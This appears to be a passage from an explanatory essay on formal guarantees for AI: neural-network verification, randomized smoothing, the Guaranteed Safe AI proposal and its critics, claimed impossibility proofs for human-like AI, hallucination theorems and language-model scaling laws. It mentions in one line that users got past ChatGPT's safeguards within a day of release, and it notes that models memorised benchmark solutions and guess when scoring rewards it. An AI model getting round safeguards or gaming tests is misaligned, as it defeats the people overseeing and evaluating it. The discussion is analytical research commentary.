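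Verifiers can be wrong too. The competition's organizers can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but they have no equally simple way to check a claimed proof. They usually discover that a proof is wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample. Some of the questions come from logic puzzles with known answers, to catch errors that every tool might share. The tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample, and the winner gave one. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers use exact real numbers in their proofs while computers run networks with rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to support each claim that a property holds with a proof that others can check.

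The competition gives only a rough idea of how fast the field is improving. The best tool on each set of questions gets 100 points however many it solved, so comparing other years' scores with those in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) would show little about progress. The organizers are considering a set of questions designed for comparing years.

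### Certificates from noisy copies

Randomized smoothing gets certificates for large networks without looking inside them. We make many copies of an image and add random noise to every colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The network labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the answer. Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives this label to a noisy copy. As long as $p$ is above one half, the winning label stays the same for every change whose Euclidean size is less than

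$$r = s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the normal quantile. A share $p$ of a normal distribution lies below the point $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations above the mean. This simplified formula is for two labels, and with more labels it gives a safe underestimate.

Suppose $s = 0.5$, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, and $p = 0.99$. The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image, with 99% of the cloud inside the region that the network classifies as "cow". Changing the image moves the cloud. In the worst case, the region ends at a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards it. Since 99% of the cloud starts on the near side, the boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 2.326 × 0.5 = 1.163. If the cloud moves less than this radius, more than half of it is still on the cow side, so "cow" is still the most common output. Cohen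 and colleagues proved that no other shape of region gives a smaller radius, and that $p$ and $s$ alone cannot guarantee a larger one.

The argument assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to networks of any size. In 2019, smoothing was the only method that had produced certificates for full-resolution images from ImageNet. With the noise level that worked best for a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues' classifier labeled 67% of the images correctly, and 49% were both correct and certified at that radius. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. More noise allows a larger radius, but it also hides details that the network needs.

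Researchers can't calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so they estimate it from a sample of noisy copies, and the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty. Larger samples increase the radius only slowly. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.99993, but with $s = 0.5$ this only raises the radius to about 1.9. The certificate also covers only the vote, not the original network, just as the compression bounds covered a compressed student rather than its teacher.

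### From pixels to objects

A radius of 1.163 sounds generous when each colour value runs from 0 to 1, and it does allow an attacker to change any one value completely. But if he spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values, each can move by only

$$\frac{1.163}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.0030$$

which is about three-quarters of one of the 255 brightness steps. Making every value one full step brighter is a change of size 1.52, so the certificate no longer applies, although hardly anyone could see the difference.

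People want a classifier to recognize a cow from another angle, in the rain or half behind a fence. These differences change many pixel values by large amounts, far beyond any radius in Cohen and colleagues' results. Researchers can also try to certify a network against camera movements directly, but the movements can be tiny. In one set of competition questions, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, or turns by angles such as a four-thousandth of a degree. A stable label can also be wrong. A network that mistakes a certain cow for a rock can still be certified to keep giving that label when the image changes slightly.

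The collision-avoidance proofs come closer to what people want, because the inputs are speeds and courses rather than pixels. An engineer might well write down a rule like "Never report clear of conflict when an intruder is close and on a collision course." But the rule covers only the network's advice, and whether the aircraft collide also depends on the sensors, the engines and what the intruder does next.

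To prove something about the outcome, researchers have to include a description of the world in the problem. Some of the competition's questions do this for small control systems. In one set, the verifier has to determine whether a controller keeps a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, stable. To make the problem easier for verifiers, the proposers replaced the equations of flight with a small neural network trained to imitate them. A proof would show that the controller is stable in the imitation, but someone would still have to show that the imitation is close enough to a real drone.

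### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want to extend this approach to the most capable AI systems. They think testing alone can't give enough assurance. They note that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had tested it for months. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

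Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verifiers to handle usefully. The competition results support him. But the proposal allows the verifier to check each output, such as a plan or a program, before it takes effect, instead of verifying the weights. A short program can be much easier to analyse than the network that wrote it. This moves most of the difficulty to the world model and the specification.

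Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. According to Dickson, this guaranteed that the program had no bugs of its own, but not that the computer would keep working or that the landing would succeed. He cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

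*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, answers such objections. It argues that a world model can be imprecise as long as every statement in it is true. If the model states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and it does, then proofs that rely on this hold whatever the exact temperature is. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation because it allows for everything that can really happen, and perhaps more. The reply also recommends a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events and switches to a simpler backup system when they differ.

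A model can be sound but useless, just as a generalization bound can be valid but vacuous. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a model that allows a set of possible reactions and requires the plan to be safe under all of them. If the set is wide enough to be trustworthy, very few plans that involve people may pass. In a comment on the reply, a critic called it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible, and another comment contains a request for a sketch of one for human psychology. The reply's example is a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but the co-author concedes that nobody had proved a limit on its error. The robot is therefore evidence that rough models can be useful, which few critics would deny.

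The same critic thought a monitor would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. This seems wrong, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor checks.

Dickson also complains that advocates promise a failure rate of zero when engineers can offer only estimates. The proposal is more flexible than that, and Dalrymple and colleagues show how doubt about the model can enter the result. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, then a plan that is provably safe for $n$ steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

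$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000, which is one reason they suggest verifying a system for a limited period and then checking it again. But nobody can prove the value of $\varepsilon$ from inside the model. It has to come from observation, so the guarantee is no more reliable than the observations.

Hatfield-Dodds concludes that a world model only moves the problem, and that researchers should instead list the threats they worry about and examine each directly. The co-author answers that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes people write them down. They agree that any safety guarantee depends mostly on the assumptions, but disagree about whether expressing them in mathematics is worth the enormous labour. The answer probably varies by domain.

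Whether a network can be proved reliable also depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that they don't know how to define "harmful" advice from a chatbot, since the harm depends on facts about the person and what she does with the advice. An easily measured substitute may fail once a capable system optimizes for it. They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the system should do, and that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, nobody can formally define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but "the car doesn't hit anyone" can be made precise with positions and speeds.

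DNA synthesis shows how much depends on the choice of specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, and a specification based on a list of forbidden sequences seems feasible. They also describe a system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would take a simulation of the human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells. A commenter on Dickson's essay called his objection unfair because of the first proposal, but it is a strong objection to the second.

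### Proofs written with the help of AI

Both sides expect AI to make some of this work easier. Dalrymple and colleagues want to train AI systems to translate mathematics and computer science into formal language and then prove the results. People wouldn't have to trust these systems or even understand the proofs, because a program of a few hundred lines can check that each step follows. Dickson doubts that AI will help enough before the dangers arrive, and skill at proving theorems wouldn't supply the missing measurements of cells and brains.

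The runner-up in the 2026 competition, Vibecheck, is a "vibe-coded" verifier, meaning that its developers described what they wanted and had an AI system write the code. It settled 3,108 questions in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers for it. This is good evidence that AI can now help build tools that recently required specialist teams. It is weaker evidence that the tools can be trusted without a separate check, because the competition would have caught a false proof only if another tool had found a counterexample or the answer was known.

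Ordinary software is the most promising use for AI-written proofs, and Hatfield-Dodds, despite his doubts, is broadly in favour of it. A program is a system of symbols, so the world model can be small. For a translation from the programming language C to Rust, Dalrymple and colleagues would model little more than the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to lack certain kinds of security hole. By 2024, researchers had solved simple cases of this problem, in which the programs only compute a result and change nothing else.

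The specification is harder to write when the old program has bugs that the new one should not copy. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI system could work out from the old code what its programmers intended, and settle the specification together with the people who use the program. The proof checker can't catch mistakes in this step. If the system mistakes a bug for a feature, it can write a program that contains the bug and a valid proof that the program meets its specification.

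## The claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

Some researchers claim to have proved that machine learning cannot produce a human-like system in any realistic amount of time. This is a much stronger claim than that large networks are hard to certify, since people can still build networks they can't certify. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents one such claimed proof, aiming to refute AI companies that call artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable and close. The paper uses AGI to mean AI that can apply any belief to any new problem, as a person can.

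### Dr. Ingenia's task

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each consisting of a situation and something a person did in it. The examples contain no errors or bias. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The paper also assumes that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist. She only has to find one that fits in her computer's memory.

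The program doesn't have to be good. Let $B$ be the set of possible behaviours and $B_s$ the behaviours that people might show in situation $s$. A program that picks at random is right with probability $|B_s|/|B|$. Dr. Ingenia needs a program $A$ for which

$$\Pr\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

where $n$ is the number of bits it takes to describe a situation. If people might do any of 10 things out of a possible 1,000, random choice is right 1% of the time, and a program that is right 2% of the time beats it. The margin $\varepsilon(n)$ may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. Her method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink faster than that either.

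The paper's main result, the Ingenia theorem, states that this task is intractable. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the input's length, such as $n^2$. For an input of 100 bits, $n^2$ is 10,000 steps, while a method that needs $2^n$ steps would take about $10^{30}$. At a billion steps per second, that is some 40 trillion years, and each extra bit would double the time. More precisely, the theorem states that the task is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, including the network verification problem that Katz and colleagues studied. Calling the task intractable therefore depends on the usual assumption that no such methods exist.

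### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction. A reduction shows that a new problem is hard by showing that anyone who could solve it quickly could also quickly solve a problem already known to be hard.

The old problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. We receive a stream of random bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than flipping a coin. We have to say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that this problem is intractable, even though the two cases are so far apart.

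Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. We give it the stream, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. If a perfect program exists, her method will sometimes return a program that beats chance. Say this happens in one run out of 100, and the program is right 51% of the time. After 500 runs, there is a better than 99% chance that at least one run has returned such a program. We can test each program on a million fresh examples, which gives a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points, small enough to tell 51% from 50%. If no short program beats chance, none of hers will, because they are all short. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that problem is intractable, she can't have such a method.

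### What the theorem would mean for present systems

Companies build their systems with methods that finish in a realistic time, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that these systems must fail at Dr. Ingenia's task. They call the systems "decoys" and argue that such systems seem human-like only in lenient tests. They extend the conclusion to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a fast way to build and combine the pieces would be a fast way to build the whole.

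Even if the theorem applied to human behaviour, some of the paper's conclusions wouldn't follow. It says that AI will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations", but a system can be wrong in that many situations and still be right nearly all the time. There are $2^{100}$ situations that take 100 bits to describe, and a system that handled 99% of them correctly would still be wrong in about $10^{28}$.

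They also claim that present systems don't meet the theorem's low standard of doing slightly better than chance. But a random string of five letters spells "Paris" about once in 12 million tries, so a chatbot that names the capital of France even occasionally does far better than chance. They could answer that this situation is very simple and that the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex, which is a fair reading of the mathematics. But NP-hardness doesn't establish the length at which a problem becomes unmanageable, and verifiers have settled thousands of instances of NP-complete problems.

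### Guerzhoy's rebuttal

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, starts with a test that works on many such arguments. He replaces the human task with one that machines can already do, and checks whether the same proof would show that task to be impossible too.

Suppose we want to learn to tell bright images from dark ones, where an image counts as bright if its average brightness is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A learner can compute each image's average and put the cut-off between the brightest image labelled "dark" and the darkest one labelled "bright". With 1,000 examples, it will on average get at most about two in every thousand new images wrong. But if we replace "situation" with "image" and "behaviour" with "bright or dark" throughout the proof, every step reads as before, so the proof would show that nobody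 can learn this task. Guerzhoy makes the same point with ImageNet, whose photographs networks learned to classify in 2012.

The proof goes wrong when it gives Dr. Ingenia's method a stream of strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, because she designed the method for human behaviour. If we give those strings to the brightness learner, it will use only their averages. It will usually score about 50%, even when a perfect program exists, and we will wrongly conclude that there is none. A method that works on one kind of data can fail on another, and the reduction needs one that works on every distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples.

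Guerzhoy traces the mistake to the symbol $\mathcal{D}$, which stands for the distribution of human situations and behaviours in the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, but for any efficiently sampled distribution in the proof. The paper's appendix requires the learner to succeed "regardless of the distribution". The theorem holds if $\mathcal{D}$ can be anything, but then it concerns learning in general, and researchers have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions can't be learned efficiently from examples. The same result for human behaviour would be new and important, but nobody has proved it. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and natural images have regularities at every scale.

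This also undermines the claim that the idealized task sets a lower limit on the real difficulty of building human-like AI. Perfect data and a low pass mark make Dr. Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's, but having to cope with every possible distribution makes it harder, so the idealized task could be harder overall.

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about SAT, an NP-complete problem. Suppose a host has a list of conditions about her guests and wants to know whether any guest list meets them all. Nobody knows a fast way to find out in general. But suppose each condition involves at most two people, such as "Ann or Bob must come" and "Bob and Carol can't both come". If Ann stays away, Bob has to come, and then Carol can't. In this special case, called 2-SAT, each choice forces the next, and a computer can follow the chains quickly. Concluding that 2-SAT can't be solved quickly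 because SAT is NP-complete would be the same mistake as in the proof.

### Can the proof be repaired?

Van Rooij and colleagues require that a computer be able to sample $\mathcal{D}$ efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this requirement excludes too little, because it still allows labels computed by a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to scramble its input beyond recovery. Nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour resembles such labels.

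A better reply would start from their view that people can in principle have infinitely many different thoughts and, with pen and paper, compute anything a computer can. If so, human behaviour includes carrying out every kind of algorithm, even the scrambling ones. Human data would then contain the hard cases the proof needs, and the two meanings of $\mathcal{D}$ would be closer.

Guerzhoy anticipated this. Working memory is small, so people write down the steps of a long calculation, and a learner that sees the steps may have a much easier job. Hiding the steps, or a secret key, can make the task impossible for uninteresting reasons. A learner can't predict messages encrypted with a secret random key as long as the message, but neither can people who lack the key, so this doesn't prevent anyone from building a human-like system. It is also unclear whether people carry out *arbitrary* algorithms.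 They may mostly use well-known ones, whose code could be in the training data.

The theorem sets a low standard for success, which makes the reply even weaker. Suppose that in 1% of situations somebody is working through a secret code, and that a program behaves acceptably in half of the remaining situations. The program then behaves acceptably at least 49.5% of the time, far above a chance level of 1%. For the theorem to hold for human behaviour as a whole, nearly everything people do would have to be as hard to learn as a secret code. Its defenders could restrict the theorem to the behaviour that is hard to learn, but they would then have to show that this behaviour matters.

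A model can also deal with unpredictable behaviour by assigning probabilities. Some sources of data are easy to sample, but their probabilities are hard to calculate. For instance, multiplying two large primes is easy for a computer, but recovering them from the product is much harder. Fortnow, in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, describes learning as producing distributions whose probabilities a computer can calculate, even when the data come from a source it can only sample. Such a model might assign equal probabilities to the possible outputs of a code and still predict most of a conversation.

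Guerzhoy does not show that machines can learn human behaviour. He says he has not proved the opposite of the theorem, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that no proof makes AGI inevitable. Learning from human data could still be intractable, but proving that would require a mathematical description of "human-like" precise enough for a theorem, and nobody has one.

The rebuttal also doesn't affect the paper's other main argument, which doesn't depend on the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues object to treating AI systems as explanations of the human mind. Many different procedures can produce the same sorted list, so nobody can tell from the list which one was used. Similarly, a system that talked exactly like a person might work quite differently inside.

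### The no-free-lunch theorem

Every learning method has an inductive bias that may suit the task, and a proof about human behaviour would also have to account for this. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, whose design seems to suit natural images. The same issue arises with the no-free-lunch theorem, which people sometimes cite as proof that a general-purpose learning machine is impossible.

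Suppose we have three photographs, each labelled "cat" or "dog", so that there are eight possible ways to label them. A learner sees the first two labels and has to predict the third. Whatever the first two are, two labellings are still possible, one with a cat in third place and one with a dog. So every learner is right in exactly four of the eight cases, whether it studies the photographs carefully or always answers "dog". *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) gives the general form of this result, which is that all learning algorithms perform equally well under a uniform distribution over problems.

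The theorem depends on that uniform distribution, which gives nearly all its weight to labellings with no pattern. On photographs that people have labelled, a learner that favours the right patterns can do far better than one that always outputs "dog". So the theorem doesn't rule out a method that does well on all the problems people can solve.

The theorem also applies to people, because a person who guesses the third label is right in four of the eight cases too. If the theorem ruled out general intelligence in machines, it would rule it out in humans as well. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) accepts this consequence for a different argument, which applies Gödel's incompleteness theorems to language models. Any finite, coherent and sufficiently expressive system of reasoning has propositions that it can't decide. The paper grants that human mathematical reasoning, if we model it as such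 a system, has the same limit. So the result doesn't identify anything that people can do and machines can't.

Many impossibility results have conditions that people leave out when repeating them. Brcic and Yampolskiy found in their survey that some theorems are too specific to be widely useful or have implicit assumptions that limit where they apply. They note, for example, that a proof that AI is uncontrollable holds "under degenerate conditions", and that in an argument that AI cannot be explained, "explanation" means a formal proof.

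### Is hallucination inevitable?

Researchers call a plausible but false statement by a language model a hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims to prove that no language model can avoid hallucinating. In the paper's formal setting, a function assigns one correct answer to each possible question, and a model hallucinates if it ever gives a different answer.

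The proof lists all models and all questions, then constructs a function that sets the correct answers so that every model gets at least one wrong. The correct answer to the first question must differ from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second must differ from the first two models' answers, and so on. In this small version, all answers are numbers, and the smallest number that the rule allows counts as correct.

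| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | "Correct" answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

By luck, Model 2 gets the first question right and Model 3 gets the second right. But Model 1 is wrong from the first question onwards, Model 2 from the second, Model 3 from the third, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong infinitely often.

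The construction is valid, but the "truth" in it is only a set of numbers chosen to contradict the models. The theorem shows that for any list of models there is some function they all get wrong, but it doesn't show that this function gives people's birthdays or the side effects of drugs. Xu and colleagues also describe more natural tasks that are too long for a fast model to finish, such as listing every string of a given length. A model would fail at this for long strings, but so would a person, and most users don't mean an incomplete list when they talk about a hallucination.

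The definition of an error also matters. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever the function gives some other answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". If the database is correct, the system never says anything false, but it still hallucinates under that definition.

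Kalai and colleagues also have a theorem, but theirs depends on the training data. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. The result assumes, roughly, that the model's probabilities match how often things occur in the text, and researchers can check this assumption.

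They think that models keep guessing after later training partly because of how tests are scored. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess can only help. They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and taking off three points for a mistake. A model that is 60% sure would then expect to score

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$$

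by answering, so it does better to admit that it doesn't know. If they are right, many hallucinations come from incentives that developers can change. Xu and colleagues' theorem could not have revealed this, because its conclusion is the same for every model and every way of training it.

### Can mathematics model a mind?

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, October 2026) makes a broader claim, restating the thesis of their book that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that computers run algorithms, that algorithms implement mathematical models, and that nobody can construct an adequate model of a human being. They consider people and their surroundings complex systems, which have no stable set of possible states and behave in ways that depend on context. In their view, mathematics can model such systems only partly and for limited purposes.

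Their formal argument relies on ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability each round. The average over many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player has about as many good rounds as bad ones, and one of each multiplies her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

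The example shows why averages can mislead, but it also shows that we can describe a non-ergodic process mathematically, since we have just calculated both results. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that one can model this gamble and say that real complex systems are different. They may be right, but they need a separate argument for that difference, because non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a system impossible to model.

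Landgrebe and Smith then point out that low training error doesn't guarantee that a network will work when the distribution changes, as with the cows on the beach. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't make success impossible. No theorem guarantees that a person will cope with a new situation either, yet they think people regularly do.

One objection they answer appeals to the theorem that large enough networks can approximate very broad classes of functions, presumably including whatever function describes intelligent behaviour. They make the familiar point that training may not find the right weights, and add that the theorem assumes a fixed function on a bounded set of inputs. They are right that the theorem can't establish that AGI is possible.

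A second objection comes from physics. A principle associated with the physicist David Deutsch holds that a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system. The brain is such a system, so a computer could in principle simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, answer that the principle is a conjecture and that a simulation would need the exact starting state of about $10^{26}$ particles, which nobody can measure. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will ever copy a brain particle by particle. But they turn the thesis into a claim about what scientists can find out, which "mathematically impossible" doesn't describe well. Landgrebe and Smith also reply that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events and couldn't predict an open environment. But people can't predict it either, and a simulated person who coped as well as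 a real one would surely count as intelligent.

An intelligent machine also probably doesn't have to be a model of a human being. Chess programs beat every grandmaster, although nobody has modeled a grandmaster's brain. Landgrebe and Smith might reply that chess, unlike life, has fixed rules. That is a reason to expect other tasks to be harder, but it would take experiments to find out how much harder.

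Finally, they consider the objection that language models already do well on benchmarks. They reply that many benchmarks are unreliable, and cite OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the solutions from memory. Memorized solutions make models look better than they are, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which makes models look worse.

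Landgrebe and Smith concede that none of this proves their thesis. A bad test can miss an ability that a system has, and their claim covers every machine that anyone could build. They predict that tests with new material, which developers can't train for, will show that models can't cope with sequences of words absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, since most long questions contain sequences that nobody has written before. They presumably mean situations that are new in some deeper sense, but they would need to define that sense before the test. They also acknowledge that models still achieve measurable, though more modest, results on benchmarks designed to resist memorization.

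## Whether performance can be predicted from scale

Developers can usually afford to train their largest language model only once, so they have to choose its size and the amount of training text in advance. Because no theorem gives the right choice, they train many smaller models, fit a formula to the results, and extrapolate to the size they can afford.

### Two scaling laws and their advice

A language model's loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it predicted for that token. Researchers average this over a large body of text. An average loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

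In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured the loss of models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights. The loss fell as a power of each of three factors, the number of weights, the amount of text and the amount of computation, as long as the other two were not limiting it. Doubling the number of weights reduced the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network had little effect, even when the ratio of its width to its depth varied by a factor of 40.

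Training a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra computation to make the model larger. They estimated that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of the computation and the best amount of text as the 0.27 power. With 100 times the computation, the model would be about 29 times larger and train on only 3.5 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

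Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion after training more than 400 models with up to 16 billion weights. They found that size and text should grow equally, so that 100 times the computation pays for a model 10 times larger and 10 times as much text. One of their three methods was to fit this formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

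The term $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. It should equal the unpredictability of language, since nobody can be sure of the next word in most sentences. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from having a finite number of weights, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The constants $A$ and $B$ set the size of these two terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. All five numbers come from the fit.

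"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used three methods to estimate the best model size for the amount of computation used to train Gopher, and they gave answers between 40 and 70 billion weights. The researchers then trained a model with 70 billion weights, called Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better than Gopher on nearly every test, and scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. In one of the three methods, the largest runs had used less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's computation. So the researchers had used a fitted formula as people might want to use a theorem, to make a good choice in a case nobody had tried.

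It was still only one comparison at that scale. Chinchilla was also trained with a slightly different optimizer (the program that adjusts the weights), and Hoffmann and colleagues warn that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have some of the test material in its training data.

### Why the advice differed

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the earlier study had gone wrong because of its learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so their shorter runs stopped before the rate had come down. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They started from a set-up close to the one Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020 and changed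 one thing at a time.

| Set-up | Best size grows as the budget to the power |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Counting the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Settings tuned for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 to account for their batch size. Learning-rate decay made little difference, and the last set-up's result agrees with that of Hoffmann and colleagues without it.

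The warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises from zero, mattered more. In the original set-up it lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens. Small models had to get through all that text to finish it, so they seemed to need more text than they did. Larger models then seemed to need hardly any more text than small ones, which suggested that extra computation should go into making models larger.

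*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of the gap to how the models' weights were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding weights, which turn each token into a list of numbers and are a negligible share of the total only in large models. The study generated artificial data from the Chinchilla formula, left out the embeddings and kept to small models. The result was roughly what Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020. The two explanations give different weight to the counting, but in both of them the discrepancy comes from small models, where a mistake can change the slope of the whole fitted line.

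### An error in the published fit

Hoffmann and colleagues' own formula also had a problem. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) wanted to check the fit but didn't have the data. They read the position and colour of each point in one of the original paper's graphs and converted the colours back into losses. This gave them 240 usable training runs.

The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per weight, but Chinchilla was trained on 20, which agreed with the other two methods. The paper gave the exponent for model size as between 0.454 and 0.455. Justifying a range that narrow would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

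Part of the problem was that the paper rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the penalty for limited text by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original team later confirmed the other cause, which was that their program averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The smaller numbers made the fitting procedure stop too early. The same thing happened each time they refitted the formula to estimate the uncertainty, so the answers hardly moved and looked very precise. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check with a more exact way of reading the graph and found a range more than forty times wider than the published one.

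The corrected fit is

$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

and we can use it to compare the two large models.

| | Weights | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest when $\alpha$ times the size penalty equals $\beta$ times the text penalty. Since $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, the two penalties should be too. Chinchilla's penalties are close to equal, while Gopher's text penalty is much larger than its size penalty.

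The correction therefore supports the main advice of 2022, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this advice also holds under various changes to the analysis. The constants are less certain. The original fit put $E$ at 1.69, while the corrected fit puts it at 1.82. The lower value would leave Chinchilla nearly 50% more to gain from further scaling.

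### How far the curve can be extended

Small errors in the fit matter because the curve is nearly flat. According to the corrected formula, ten times Chinchilla's computation would lower the loss only from 1.97 to 1.92. So if the predicted loss is off by 0.05, the estimate of the computation needed to reach a given loss is off by a factor of about ten.

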